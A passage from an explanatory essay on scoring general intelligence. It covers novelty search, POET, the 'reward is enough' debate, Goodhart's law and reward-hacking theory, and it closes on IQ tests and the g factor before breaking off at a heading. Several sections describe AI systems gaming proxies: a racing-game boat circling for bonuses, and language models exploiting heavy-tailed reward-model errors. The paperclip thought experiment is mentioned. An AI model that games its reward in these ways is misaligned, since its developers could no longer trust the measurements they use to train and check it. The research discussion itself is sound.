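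Novelty worked in the enclosed mazes partly because the robots had few new things to do. Once they had ended up in all the easy places, the only new places left were further along the route. When two outer walls were removed, a robot could get a high novelty score by wandering off into the empty space outside, and hardly any run solved the maze. Novelty also solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs when Lehman and Stanley described behaviour by distance from the goal alone, so that any two robots at the same distance counted as behaving identically.

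Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding from their results that novelty is the better method in general, and suggest using it to find rough solutions that an ordinary objective can then improve. The warning seems right, especially for a search for general intelligence, because the possible behaviours of a mind are more like the open field than the enclosed maze, and nobody knows which differences between minds would be worth counting as new. A correct score was no use as a guide in the hard maze, but Lehman and Stanley still needed it to tell when a robot had reached the goal and the search could stop.

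### POET: inventing the problems as well

Instead of aiming at intelligence, Clune proposes open-ended search, in which an algorithm keeps inventing new problems and solving them. He takes the idea from natural evolution, which produced human minds without selecting for them. Gazelles created a niche for cheetahs, and cheetahs created one for the microorganisms that live inside them, so each solution became part of the problem another species had to solve.

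Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a small version of this with Clune and Stanley. The problems are two-dimensional obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground, and the solutions are neural networks that control a two-legged walker. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, and then repeats these steps:

1. It picks courses whose walkers score at least 200, which usually means they can reach the end, and makes new courses by randomly changing the size of the obstacles.
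2. It tries a copy of the old course's walker on each new course, and rejects the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it gives priority to courses unlike those it has already seen.
3. It trains each walker on its own course by testing slightly altered copies of the network and shifting the network towards the copies that scored best.
4. From time to time it tries the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, the visitor's network replaces the resident's.

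The last step was essential. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along on its knees. Its copy on a course with small stumps kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the standing walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training, and it still hadn't learned to stand after 3,000 further rounds on the flat course. With transfers switched off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category.

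Wang and colleagues also took courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them. Success required a score of 230, but the best scores in five attempts were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough hills and 13.6 on high stumps. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so they had learned to stand still in front of the first serious obstacle. Training on a series of gradually harder courses worked better, but still failed on the harder categories, even with as much computation as POET had used.

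This comparison favours POET somewhat, because all the test courses were ones it had solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee a solution to a course picked in advance. So the experiment is good evidence that direct training can miss solutions that exist, but weaker evidence that open-ended search would find the particular solution a person wants.

POET's world is far too limited for general intelligence to emerge in it. Clune points out that a simulator that can only vary gaps, stumps and hills will never produce a problem about doors, chess or mathematics. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, adds that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. Clune wants a system that could generate any learning environment, but says he doesn't know what score should decide which environments to keep. The developer would therefore still need a fitness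 function, but for choosing problems instead of measuring intelligence.

He sees it as an advantage that open-ended search needs no definition or measure of general AI, because "we will know it when we see it". People might recognise a system that invented its own physics, but a run could produce millions of candidates, most of them mediocre, and somebody would have to decide which to look at and when to stop. In practice that requires some kind of test, even if only at the end.

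### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) also argues that nobody has to score intelligence, but for a different reason. It hypothesises that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. To avoid hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to store them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need a similar range of skills, including enough social intelligence to persuade children to make less mess. Almost any simple reward might therefore be enough to produce intelligence if the world is complicated enough.

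This is mainly an argument about the finished agent. A squirrel with the highest possible reward may well have all those abilities, but that doesn't mean a search starting from bacteria would ever produce it. Silver and colleagues conjecture that trial and error in a rich environment would be enough, and they recognise that an agent can't learn from a long stream of experience without feedback along the way.

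Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing until the game ended. Although this reward looks as sparse as the IQ test for bacteria, it remains informative because AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Even when two hopeless players meet, one of them wins, and the opponent then improves at the same rate as the learner. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) criticizes the hypothesis as too vague to mean much and unsupported by specific evidence. AlphaZero does seem to be specific evidence, though only about board games. Clune, who admires such self-play, notes that no amount of it in Go will produce a program that can drive or write poetry.

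Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that reward matters but deny that it can be a scalar, or single number. They want agents to receive a separate number for each objective, partly because adding up objectives with fixed weights can rule out sensible compromises. Suppose three ways of driving score 10 for speed and 0 for safety, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4. A passenger who wants some of both would choose the last. With weights of one half each, the totals are 5, 5 and 4, and shifting weight towards either quality raises one of the extremes above 5, so the compromise never wins. Taking the lower of the two scores would select it, so this is an objection to weighted sums rather than to single numbers. Vamplew and colleagues add that some preferences, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break ties, can't be turned into a single number, which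 is correct when both qualities vary continuously.

Vamplew and colleagues also use evolution as evidence. Natural selection has one criterion, reproduction, but the animals it produced have many drives that work on different timescales. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Few of these drives involve any idea of reproduction. They suggest that such internal rewards may help because they are less sparse. An animal that tastes a nutrient gets a signal at once, long before the food affects its survival or offspring. If so, a single distant criterion eventually led to intelligence partly by producing animals with more frequent internal signals.

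Silver and colleagues could answer that this is what they meant, since the drives arose to serve one criterion. Vamplew and colleagues grant that something similar could happen in a machine, but think it more practical for engineers to build in several objectives than to wait for an agent to develop them. They also worry about safety, since an agent could be very intelligent and still pursue something that nobody wants. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles that learns to use tools, persuade people and found a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues find this uncomfortably close to a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every resource.

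### Next-word prediction

Language models have since provided a test of these ideas on a much larger scale than mazes or obstacle courses. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text to predict each next word from the words before it (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). The model assigns a probability to every word it knows, and its loss is

loss = −log₂(probability given to the word that actually came next)

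An untrained model that spreads its guesses evenly over 50,000 words gives the right one a probability of 1/50,000, for a loss of about 15.6. If a small change to the model doubles that probability, the loss falls to 14.6, even though the model would still almost never guess the word. The loss can therefore show an improvement long before the model can do anything useful. The signal is also dense, because each word produces a score and a single page has hundreds of words.

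Next-word prediction was not meant to define intelligence. Lecture slides on *Reward is enough* from McGill University list it beside parsing and sentiment analysis as an objective for one specialised ability, language. It would also be a strange measure of intelligence, because a perfect predictor would have to expect spelling mistakes wherever people tend to make them. Yet models trained on it learned to translate, summarise, write programs and answer questions about law and medicine, with no separate score for each, probably because all of these abilities help with prediction. Being able to multiply helps a model predict what follows "17 × 23 =", and knowing some chemistry helps it predict the next line of a chemistry textbook.

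This resembles the squirrel argument, with human writing in place of the forest. It supports the idea that a simple objective can produce many abilities if the material is rich enough. Vamplew and colleagues claim that the more sophisticated uses of language, such as persuading somebody without losing their trust, are far more likely to come from an agent with several objectives. A model trained to lower one number can write a tactful and persuasive letter, which weakens their claim.

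But the people who wrote the text had many objectives, and they could already multiply, persuade and do chemistry. A model that learns from their writing starts with the results of human evolution and several thousand years of culture. The reward-is-enough hypothesis also requires an agent to collect rewards by acting in a world, which the model doesn't do during this stage. The success of language models therefore shows that open-ended search isn't the only way around a sparse objective, but it doesn't show that reward alone could have produced the same abilities from nothing.

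Hackett, in *The biggest mistake in AI research*, objects that language models have no goals and can't be left alone to "wonder what to do next". Anyone who counts choosing goals as part of intelligence, as Gershman might, could conclude that training models to predict the next word has not produced intelligence. But that training took models from random guesses to a wide range of abilities. No exam in law or medicine could have done this, because an untrained model would have failed every question.

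Such exams become useful as training targets after this first stage. Developers then commonly train the model on human preferences and use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs that have to pass a set of tests. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and training favours the ones that scored above the group's average. If the model has a one-in-four chance of success, five attempts will include both successes and failures about 76 per cent of the time. If its chance is one in a million, nearly every group will consist of five failures, so no attempt will score above the average. An untrained network's chance would be far lower than that. This fits Clune's view that aiming directly at a task works only when the learner is already close.

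On some tasks, even a trained model succeeds too rarely to learn from correct answers alone, so developers look for a score that rewards partial progress. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) adds such a score for search agents, which are language models that look up information before they answer. The reward is the accuracy of the answer plus a quarter of a score for progress in finding the relevant information, with both scores running from 0 to 1. If five attempts all end in wrong answers, but two have a progress score of 0.8 and the rest have 0, those two get a reward of 0.2 and the rest get 0, so the model can still learn from the difference. The bonus can't exceed 0.25, so a completely right answer always earns more than a completely wrong one.

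## How optimising a proxy separates it from its target

A bonus for partial progress gives a learner more feedback, but it is also another proxy, and training will raise it whether or not the answers improve. Economists and social scientists ran into this problem with people in the 1970s.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new way of managing the money supply, with results that *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) calls troublesome and at times unhappy. Economists had found fairly steady relationships between the amount of money in an economy and quantities such as income and interest rates. Central banks then chose particular measures of money as targets, and the relationships broke down. In a later account, reposted online as *goodharts law* (2018), Charles Goodhart grants that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 might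 have weakened the relationships anyway, but he found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed worst for the chosen targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked, as a throwaway joke, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

Most people now quote a shorter version of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular. This wording makes a stronger claim than Goodhart did, since he said only that regularities tend to collapse.

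In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell observes that modern societies keep launching projects to improve themselves and often can't tell whether the projects worked. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely the indicator is to damage the activity that it was supposed to track. If a government funds schools by their exam results, for example, the results may become a worse guide to learning, and the lessons may become worse too.

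### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy and its target diverge. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, happens with every inexact measure, even when nobody cheats or changes their behaviour. If a test score is ability plus luck, for example, selecting the highest scorers also selects for good luck.

Suppose that a test correlates at 0.7 with general intelligence, and that the two are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that the average intelligence of people with a given score rises in a straight line with the score. A candidate scores 3 standard deviations above average (the standard deviation is the usual unit of distance from an average). Then

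expected intelligence = 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 standard deviations above average

On the usual IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, a score of 145 would suggest an intelligence of about 131. One person in 740 scores at least 145, while one in 56 has an intelligence of at least 131. The test is still useful for selection, because a candidate who scores 145 has only about a one in 600 chance of being below average in intelligence. Choosing a candidate with an even higher score also helps. Someone who scores 4 standard deviations above the mean has an expected intelligence 2.8 standard deviations above it. The shortfall has grown from 0.9 to 1.2 standard deviations, but expected intelligence is still higher.

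*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the similar example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and calls this the easiest form of the problem to beat, because anyone who knows the correlation can lower their expectations accordingly. But this correction relies heavily on the assumption of joint normality, which guarantees that the straight line continues however far up the scale the selection goes.

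In extremal Goodhart, the usual relationship between proxy and target changes or breaks down at extreme values. Among ordinary schoolchildren, faster readers probably understand more, but a school that pushed its pupils to read 2,000 words a minute would end up with pupils who skim. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this case, in which a simple rule fitted only the observed range, from one in which the instrument itself behaves differently at the extremes, like a wind gauge in a gale beyond its design limits. Similarly, if mathematicians took a maths test for ten-year-olds, nearly all of them would get full marks, and the remaining differences would mostly reflect careless mistakes. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than ordinary bad luck, because the change can be sharp.

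Causal Goodhart comes from intervening instead of selecting. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two tests whose scores correlate partly because some students are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains all the students in test-taking, that skill no longer separates them, and the correlation will probably fall. A teacher could also change the marks, which would not improve learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so length correlates with quality, but a system rewarded for length will write longer answers that are no better.

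In the remaining mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, someone else knows the measure and has other goals. For example, some American universities reportedly rejected their best-qualified applicants, who were likely to go elsewhere, to look more selective and improve their ratings. Teaching to the test is often adversarial too. Whether a case is causal or adversarial depends on who is acting. If a teacher alters the marks on a measure he set himself, the case is causal, because he has made his own measure unreliable. It is adversarial if his pay depends on the marks, because he is then deceiving whoever reads them.

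### Ten hours to prepare

Unlike selection, training changes the candidates, and it can make even a perfect correlation between score and ability worthless. Suppose a learner has 10 hours to prepare for a test. An hour of real study adds 1 point to both ability and the score. An hour spent on test tricks, such as learning the examiner's habits, adds 3 points to the score and nothing to ability.

score = ability hours + 3 × trick hours

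| Ability hours | Trick hours | Score | Ability gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 0 |

Every hour that the learner moves from study to tricks adds 2 points, so the best possible score comes with no ability gained.

Suppose a researcher had studied a class before anybody cared about the score. Some students worked for 2 hours, scored 4 and gained 1 in ability. Others worked for 10 hours, scored 20 and gained 5. They all split their time evenly, so the score was always four times the gain in ability, and the correlation was 1. The researcher would have no reason to doubt the test, and a school that used it to pick students from this class would get the ones who had learned most. But the correlation depended on how these students split their time, and a student who sets out to maximise the score will split it differently.

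The harm depends on how many tricks there are to learn. If they take only 2 hours, students get the highest score by spending 2 hours on tricks and 8 on study, which gives them a score of 14 and an ability of 8. Students who split their 10 hours evenly gained less ability, so using the flawed test as a target has done some good.

### When can a proxy be hacked?

A learner who spends all 10 hours on tricks is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the score by a route that does not serve the purpose of the task. A well-known case from machine learning is a boat in a racing video game that went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, wanted to know when a proxy is safe from this. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies (rules for behaving) π and π′ such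 that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the total reward that a policy can expect. In words, moving from π to π′ improves the score and makes the real result worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A proxy reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot cleans each room fully or not at all. Any gain in the score is at least one room, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most one, so a higher score never leaves the owner worse off. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1, while cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer, scores 0.

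Even the safer reward fails if the robot can randomise its actions. One policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, for a score of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5. Another cleans the attic 40 per cent of the time and always cleans the kitchen, for a score of 0.4 and a true value of 1.4. The worse policy gets the higher score. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all randomised policies, or any set that includes every slight variation on some policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. Restricting the set to policies that already score well doesn't help. If the set is finite and its members behave differently, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but the proof doesn't give a designer a way to recognise a good one without knowing the true reward.

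The theorems cover environments with a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues also admit that their definition is very strict, because a single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable even if no training run would ever find it. They remark that a dishwashing score would fail to reward a robot for solving climate change, but this hardly matters because a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to do that. They cite another group that deliberately built flawed proxies in nine settings and found that training led to hacking in five.

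*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. By this standard, the learner who drops from 5 hours of study to none has hacked the test, and the learner who does 8 hours of study and 2 of tricks has not, although both used tricks. This definition seems more useful for deciding whether to train on a score, because it compares the effect of training with that of leaving things alone.

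### Leaving something out

Any test of general intelligence will omit some abilities, just as the reward for cleaning omitted a room. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens to the goals a proxy omits when all the goals compete for the same resources. In their example, a website that recommends content has four goals: advertising revenue, good engagement, variety and the well-being of its community. The true value is the sum of the four, and because users' attention is limited, the sum of the four values squared cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

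Suppose the site starts with 1 for each of these and 7 for each of the others. Optimisation then shifts attention towards revenue and engagement.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first half of the process is an improvement, because the site had been neglecting revenue and engagement. The second half leaves the site worse off than it was at the start. The proxy rises throughout, so the proxy column does not show where the improvement turns into decline.

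Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, it drives every omitted quantity to its minimum. They also give conditions under which the true value eventually falls without limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted quantity must be able to fall far enough. The second condition matters for tests because a learner's knowledge of chemistry can't fall below zero, which limits the loss from leaving chemistry out of an exam.

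The model also assumes that more of one thing eventually means less of another. This is true of how a student divides their hours, and probably of how a small network uses its capacity, but practising reading doesn't obviously make anyone worse at arithmetic. Where abilities support one another, a partial test could be a better target than the theorem implies.

### Rare, enormous errors

The size of a test's rare errors matters more than the size of its typical error. Suppose that a test measures ability perfectly, except that a glitch adds 10 standard deviations to one paper in a thousand, at random. The scores still correlate with ability at 0.95. If a school admits everybody who scores above 2, their average ability is about 2.3. With a cutoff of 3, it falls to 1.9. A cutoff of 4 admits about one candidate in 970, and their average ability is only 0.13, because nearly all of them got in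 through the glitch. If the school admitted the same share using the test that correlated at only 0.7, with normally distributed errors, their average ability would be about 2.35.

A correlation measured before optimisation therefore does not show how well a proxy will track its target under optimisation. A test with a correlation of 0.95 can be a worse basis for strict selection than one with 0.7, and the class that split its time evenly had a correlation of 1. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems and concludes that designers need to check a proxy under the selection and interventions it will guide. It adds that this does not mean every proxy becomes harmful or that more optimisation always makes things worse.

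The glitch has a fixed size, so a cutoff above 10 would start to pick out able people again. With a heavy-tailed error there are glitches of every size, and the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as V + X, where V is the target and X is the error. If X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

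average of V among those with V + X ≥ t → average of V among everybody, as t increases

so extreme selection does no better than picking at random. If X is independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average of V among those selected grows without limit instead.

They prove a related result about training. Developers who train language models on human preferences usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, hoping that the score stays reliable close to that model. If the score's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward while hardly drifting at all and being no more useful than before. It can do this by very occasionally giving an answer with an extremely high score.

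Independence is a strong assumption, and without it the reassuring result for light-tailed errors can fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of ability but occur only among people within 1 standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then go to people of middling ability with large positive errors, because abler people have no errors to raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues say that the ability of those selected tends to 0, but it should tend to 1, the top of the middling range. Either way, even unlimited selection ends up choosing people no more than 1 standard deviation above the average. They suspect that this sort of dependence explains why reward models with light-tailed errors can still fail when researchers optimise hard against them.

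### When the law is mild

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign case, in which the correlation disappears among the highest scorers but the target keeps rising. They prove that this happens when target and error are jointly normal and the target varies more than the error. The test with a correlation of 0.7 narrowly misses the second condition, but the same result holds if its errors are normal and independent of intelligence. Among people who score at least 3 standard deviations above average on this test, the correlation between score and intelligence is only about 0.25, yet raising the cutoff still selects people who are more intelligent on average.

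*Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies language models trained on legal reasoning, tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward during training and treats a drift towards zero as a sign of trouble. A fall in correlation is a good reason to look more closely, but it can be harmless. The method also requires a measurement of the true reward, which nobody has for general intelligence.

At the other extreme, Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which stricter selection on the score pushes the target towards its minimum. They let the size of the error depend on the target, so that the least able candidates tend to get the largest errors. Surprisingly, the target falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. A designer would therefore need to know which candidates tend to get large errors, as well as how heavy the tail is.

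The law can also be mild when the optimiser is weak. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But it also proves that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy improves on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. It calls this Goldilocks' law. The middle row of the recommendation example is similar, because a system that could only get halfway would have been a success.

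### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious response is to stop optimising early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a stopping rule in simulated environments, and in every case it prevented the true reward from falling. But the rule is pessimistic and often stops too soon, losing between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Without such a rule, somebody has to measure the true value now and then to know when to stop, because the proxy will still be rising at that point.

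A hidden test can provide that measurement. The learner trains on one set of questions, and the examiner keeps another set back. This catches memorised answers, but not a trick that works on any test in the same format. Hidden tests also become less reliable with reuse. If a developer tests 100 equally good versions of a system and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will on average be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations of random error. The developer has then optimised against the hidden test without seeing its questions. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes.

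Examiners can also keep changing the test. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in their model if the person in charge always puts the most neglected goals into the proxy and updates it before the system has moved too far. On the recommendation site, this would mean rewarding revenue and engagement until all four goals stood at 5, and then stopping. The proof requires a system that doesn't waste resources and a person who can see all four quantities at every stage, including community well-being, which was originally too hard to measure. Changing the questions on an ability test also makes it harder to compare scores from year to year.

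Capping the score removes the incentive to exploit enormous scoring errors, but it also hides real differences above the cap. Kwa and colleagues point out that capped rewards would give a trading program no incentive to avoid a huge loss.

Using several measures at once helps if their errors differ, and Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest it as a subject for future work. Suppose that four tests each correlate at 0.7 with intelligence and have independent errors. Their average correlates at 0.89, so a candidate whose average score is 3 standard deviations above the mean has an expected intelligence about 2.7 standard deviations above it, instead of 2.1 with a single test. If each test has its own tricks, an hour spent learning one set adds 3 points to one test but only 0.75 to the average, while an hour of study adds 1 point to all four. The learner with 10 hours now does best by studying for all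 of them. However, four tests take more work to write and mark than one, and if the same tricks work on all four, an hour of tricks again adds 3 points to the average.

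## IQ tests and what training does to people's scores

For more than a century, psychologists have measured intelligence with scores that combine results on several tests. People have tried for decades to raise these scores through practice, coaching, memory training and extra years of school. Scores usually go up, but it is harder to tell whether intelligence does too, partly because psychologists disagree about what the tests have in common.

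### How an IQ score is made

In 1947, Scotland gave the Moray House Test to 70,805 children aged about eleven. They had 45 minutes to answer questions on topics such as opposites, analogies, arithmetic and following directions. The highest possible score was 76. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) studied 1,091 people, most of whom had taken this test as children. They took it again at about 70. At eleven they had scored 49 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.4.

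A raw score means little by itself, so test publishers compare it with the scores of a norm group, a representative sample of people of the same age. They set the group's average at 100 and its standard deviation at 15:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If the raw scores don't follow a bell curve, publishers usually convert ranks to IQs instead, so that the IQs do. The Scottish group was somewhat brighter than the country as a whole, but it can serve as an example of a norm group. A child with a raw score of 60.4 was one standard deviation above average, which gives an IQ of 115, in the top sixth of the group. By the age of 70 the group's average had risen to 64.3, with a standard deviation of 8.6, so a 70-year-old with the same score would have an IQ of only 93, in the bottom third.

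An IQ is a person's rank among other people, converted to a score on a bell curve. The scale has no true zero, so somebody with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as somebody with 70. It has no unit of ability either. Going from 100 to 115 takes a person past another 34 per cent of the population, and going from 115 to 130 takes them past another 14 per cent, but nobody knows whether the two steps require the same amount of extra ability.

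A breeder using IQ as a fitness function could pick the best candidates from a group. But if the breeder calculated new norms in every round, the average would be 100 each time, even if all the candidates had improved. Keeping the old norms would show the improvement until candidates reached the maximum raw score.

Test-makers have little use for questions that everybody gets right or everybody gets wrong, because these don't distinguish between people. Understanding a simple spoken sentence is a considerable mental feat, but nearly all adults can do it, so it contributes almost nothing to differences in IQ.

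### The positive manifold and the g factor

At 70, the Scottish group took ten different tests. These are the correlations between four of them:

| | Stories | Symbols | Patterns | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering stories | 1 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Matching symbols to digits at speed | 0.31 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Completing patterns | 0.33 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Repeating digits backwards | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1 |

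All the correlations are positive, as are those among the other tests, which range from 0.16 to 0.62. Psychologists call this the positive manifold. Some correlations could have been negative, since people who spent their time on words might have been worse than others at patterns.

The g factor is a single number that summarises the positive manifold. One way to extract it is to put all the tests on the same scale, in standard deviations from the average, and find the weighted sum that accounts for as much of the variation in the scores as possible. For these four tests, the sum is roughly

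g = 0.34 × stories + 0.35 × symbols + 0.38 × patterns + 0.35 × digits

This sum accounts for 50 per cent of the variation in the four scores. If the tests had been uncorrelated, no such sum could have accounted for more than 25 per cent. A test's correlation with g is its g loading, and here the loadings range from 0.67 for stories to 0.76 for patterns. Strict factor analysis also separates out the variation specific to each test, but the result is usually similar. For all ten tests, the first factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation.

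The choice of tests seems to affect the g factor surprisingly little. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that g factors from independently built sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95.

Some tests have more in common than g alone can explain. In the Scottish group, the two speed tests correlated at 0.62. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory therefore arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, used on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, such as vocabulary. Rotating flat shapes in the mind is an example of a narrow ability. The middle layer is less clear-cut than the top. When Ritchie and colleagues looked for two factors in their ten tests, they got one for timed tests and one for the rest. When they looked for four, they got speed, verbal memory,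 reasoning and working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

A high score doesn't show that a particular person's abilities are general, even though the g in "g factor" stands for general. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, compares an agent that scores 0.85, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75 on five tasks with one that scores 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Both average 0.8, but the second fails one task completely. The g factor describes how scores correlate across a population, and would change with a different population or different tasks.

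Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, compares g with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to be better than average at climbing and swimming, so tests of athletic ability would produce a general factor too. That factor would only cover things human bodies do, so a high score wouldn't mean that someone could live on the ocean floor.

### What IQ predicts

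*Score gains on g-loaded tests* (te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier, 2007) describes IQ scores as the best general predictor of success in education, job training and work. In the Scottish group, IQ at eleven correlated at 0.42 with years of education completed, which means it accounted for 18 per cent of the variation (0.42 squared). The figure for Scotland as a whole was probably higher, because childhood scores varied less within the group than across the country. IQ at eleven also correlated at 0.67 with scores on the same test almost 60 years later.

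The correlation between IQ and job performance depends heavily on how researchers correct for the narrow range of IQs among employees, because an employer can observe the performance only of people it has hired. Suppose IQ correlates at 0.25 with performance among a firm's employees. The standard correction raises the correlation to 0.36 if IQ varied 1.5 times as much among the applicants, and to 0.46 if it varied twice as much. Two researchers with the same data could therefore publish quite different estimates. Some psychologists also argue that tests of specific abilities predict performance better than g does in certain jobs.

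### Four explanations of g

The oldest explanation is that g is a real property of a person that affects performance on every test. Charles Spearman, who discovered the positive manifold in 1904, thought of it as mental energy, and later researchers have suggested the speed or efficiency of the brain. Such a property would explain the correlations between test scores, but van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, object that a century of research has produced no agreement on what g is or how it works in the brain.

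Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that tests correlate because they use some of the same small mental processes, or "bonds". If there are 100 independent bonds and each test uses 40 of them at random, any two tests will share 16 on average, so their scores will correlate at about 16/40, or 0.4, similar to the correlations in the table. The tests would produce a g factor with no general ability behind it, since the chance that ten of them all share even one bond is only about 1 per cent.

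Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although a narrow test should use few bonds. They also pointed out that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards are clearly similar tasks, yet scores on the two often correlate only modestly. Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure these findings are robust. They think some overlap between tests is inevitable, because it is probably impossible to design a test that uses just one process.

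Their own explanation, mutualism, is that abilities help one another to grow. Language helps a child to reason, for instance, and reasoning helps with language. In the model that van der Maas and others introduced in 2006, each ability grows at the rate

aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ, summed over every other ability j

where xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone and Mᵢⱼ is the amount of help it gets from ability j. The limit Kᵢ depends on genes and environment. Growth stops when

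xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

If a child's two abilities have limits of 10 and 6, and M is 0.2 in both directions, the abilities settle at about 11.7 and 8.3. If the two limits vary equally and independently across children, the resulting abilities will correlate at 0.38, even though no common cause connects the limits. Gilles Gignac objects that g is already stable at age three, whereas mutualism should take years to produce the correlations. Van der Maas and a colleague have replied that his main premise is wrong.

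Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is a more specific version of Thomson's idea. It holds that test questions require several processes, some specific to a subject and others more general, such as keeping attention on the task. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that no single process is needed for every question on every test, but the general ones are needed often enough to act as a bottleneck. A large vocabulary, for example, won't make up for repeatedly losing track of the question. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, a strength in one subject-specific process can make up for a weakness in another from the same subject, but a strength in one general process can't make up for a weakness in another.

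More than one of these explanations may be true, and the correlations alone aren't enough to show which are. Van der Maas and colleagues note that a simple version of mutualism predicts exactly the same pattern of correlations as a simple version of the common-cause theory.

### Why the explanation matters for training

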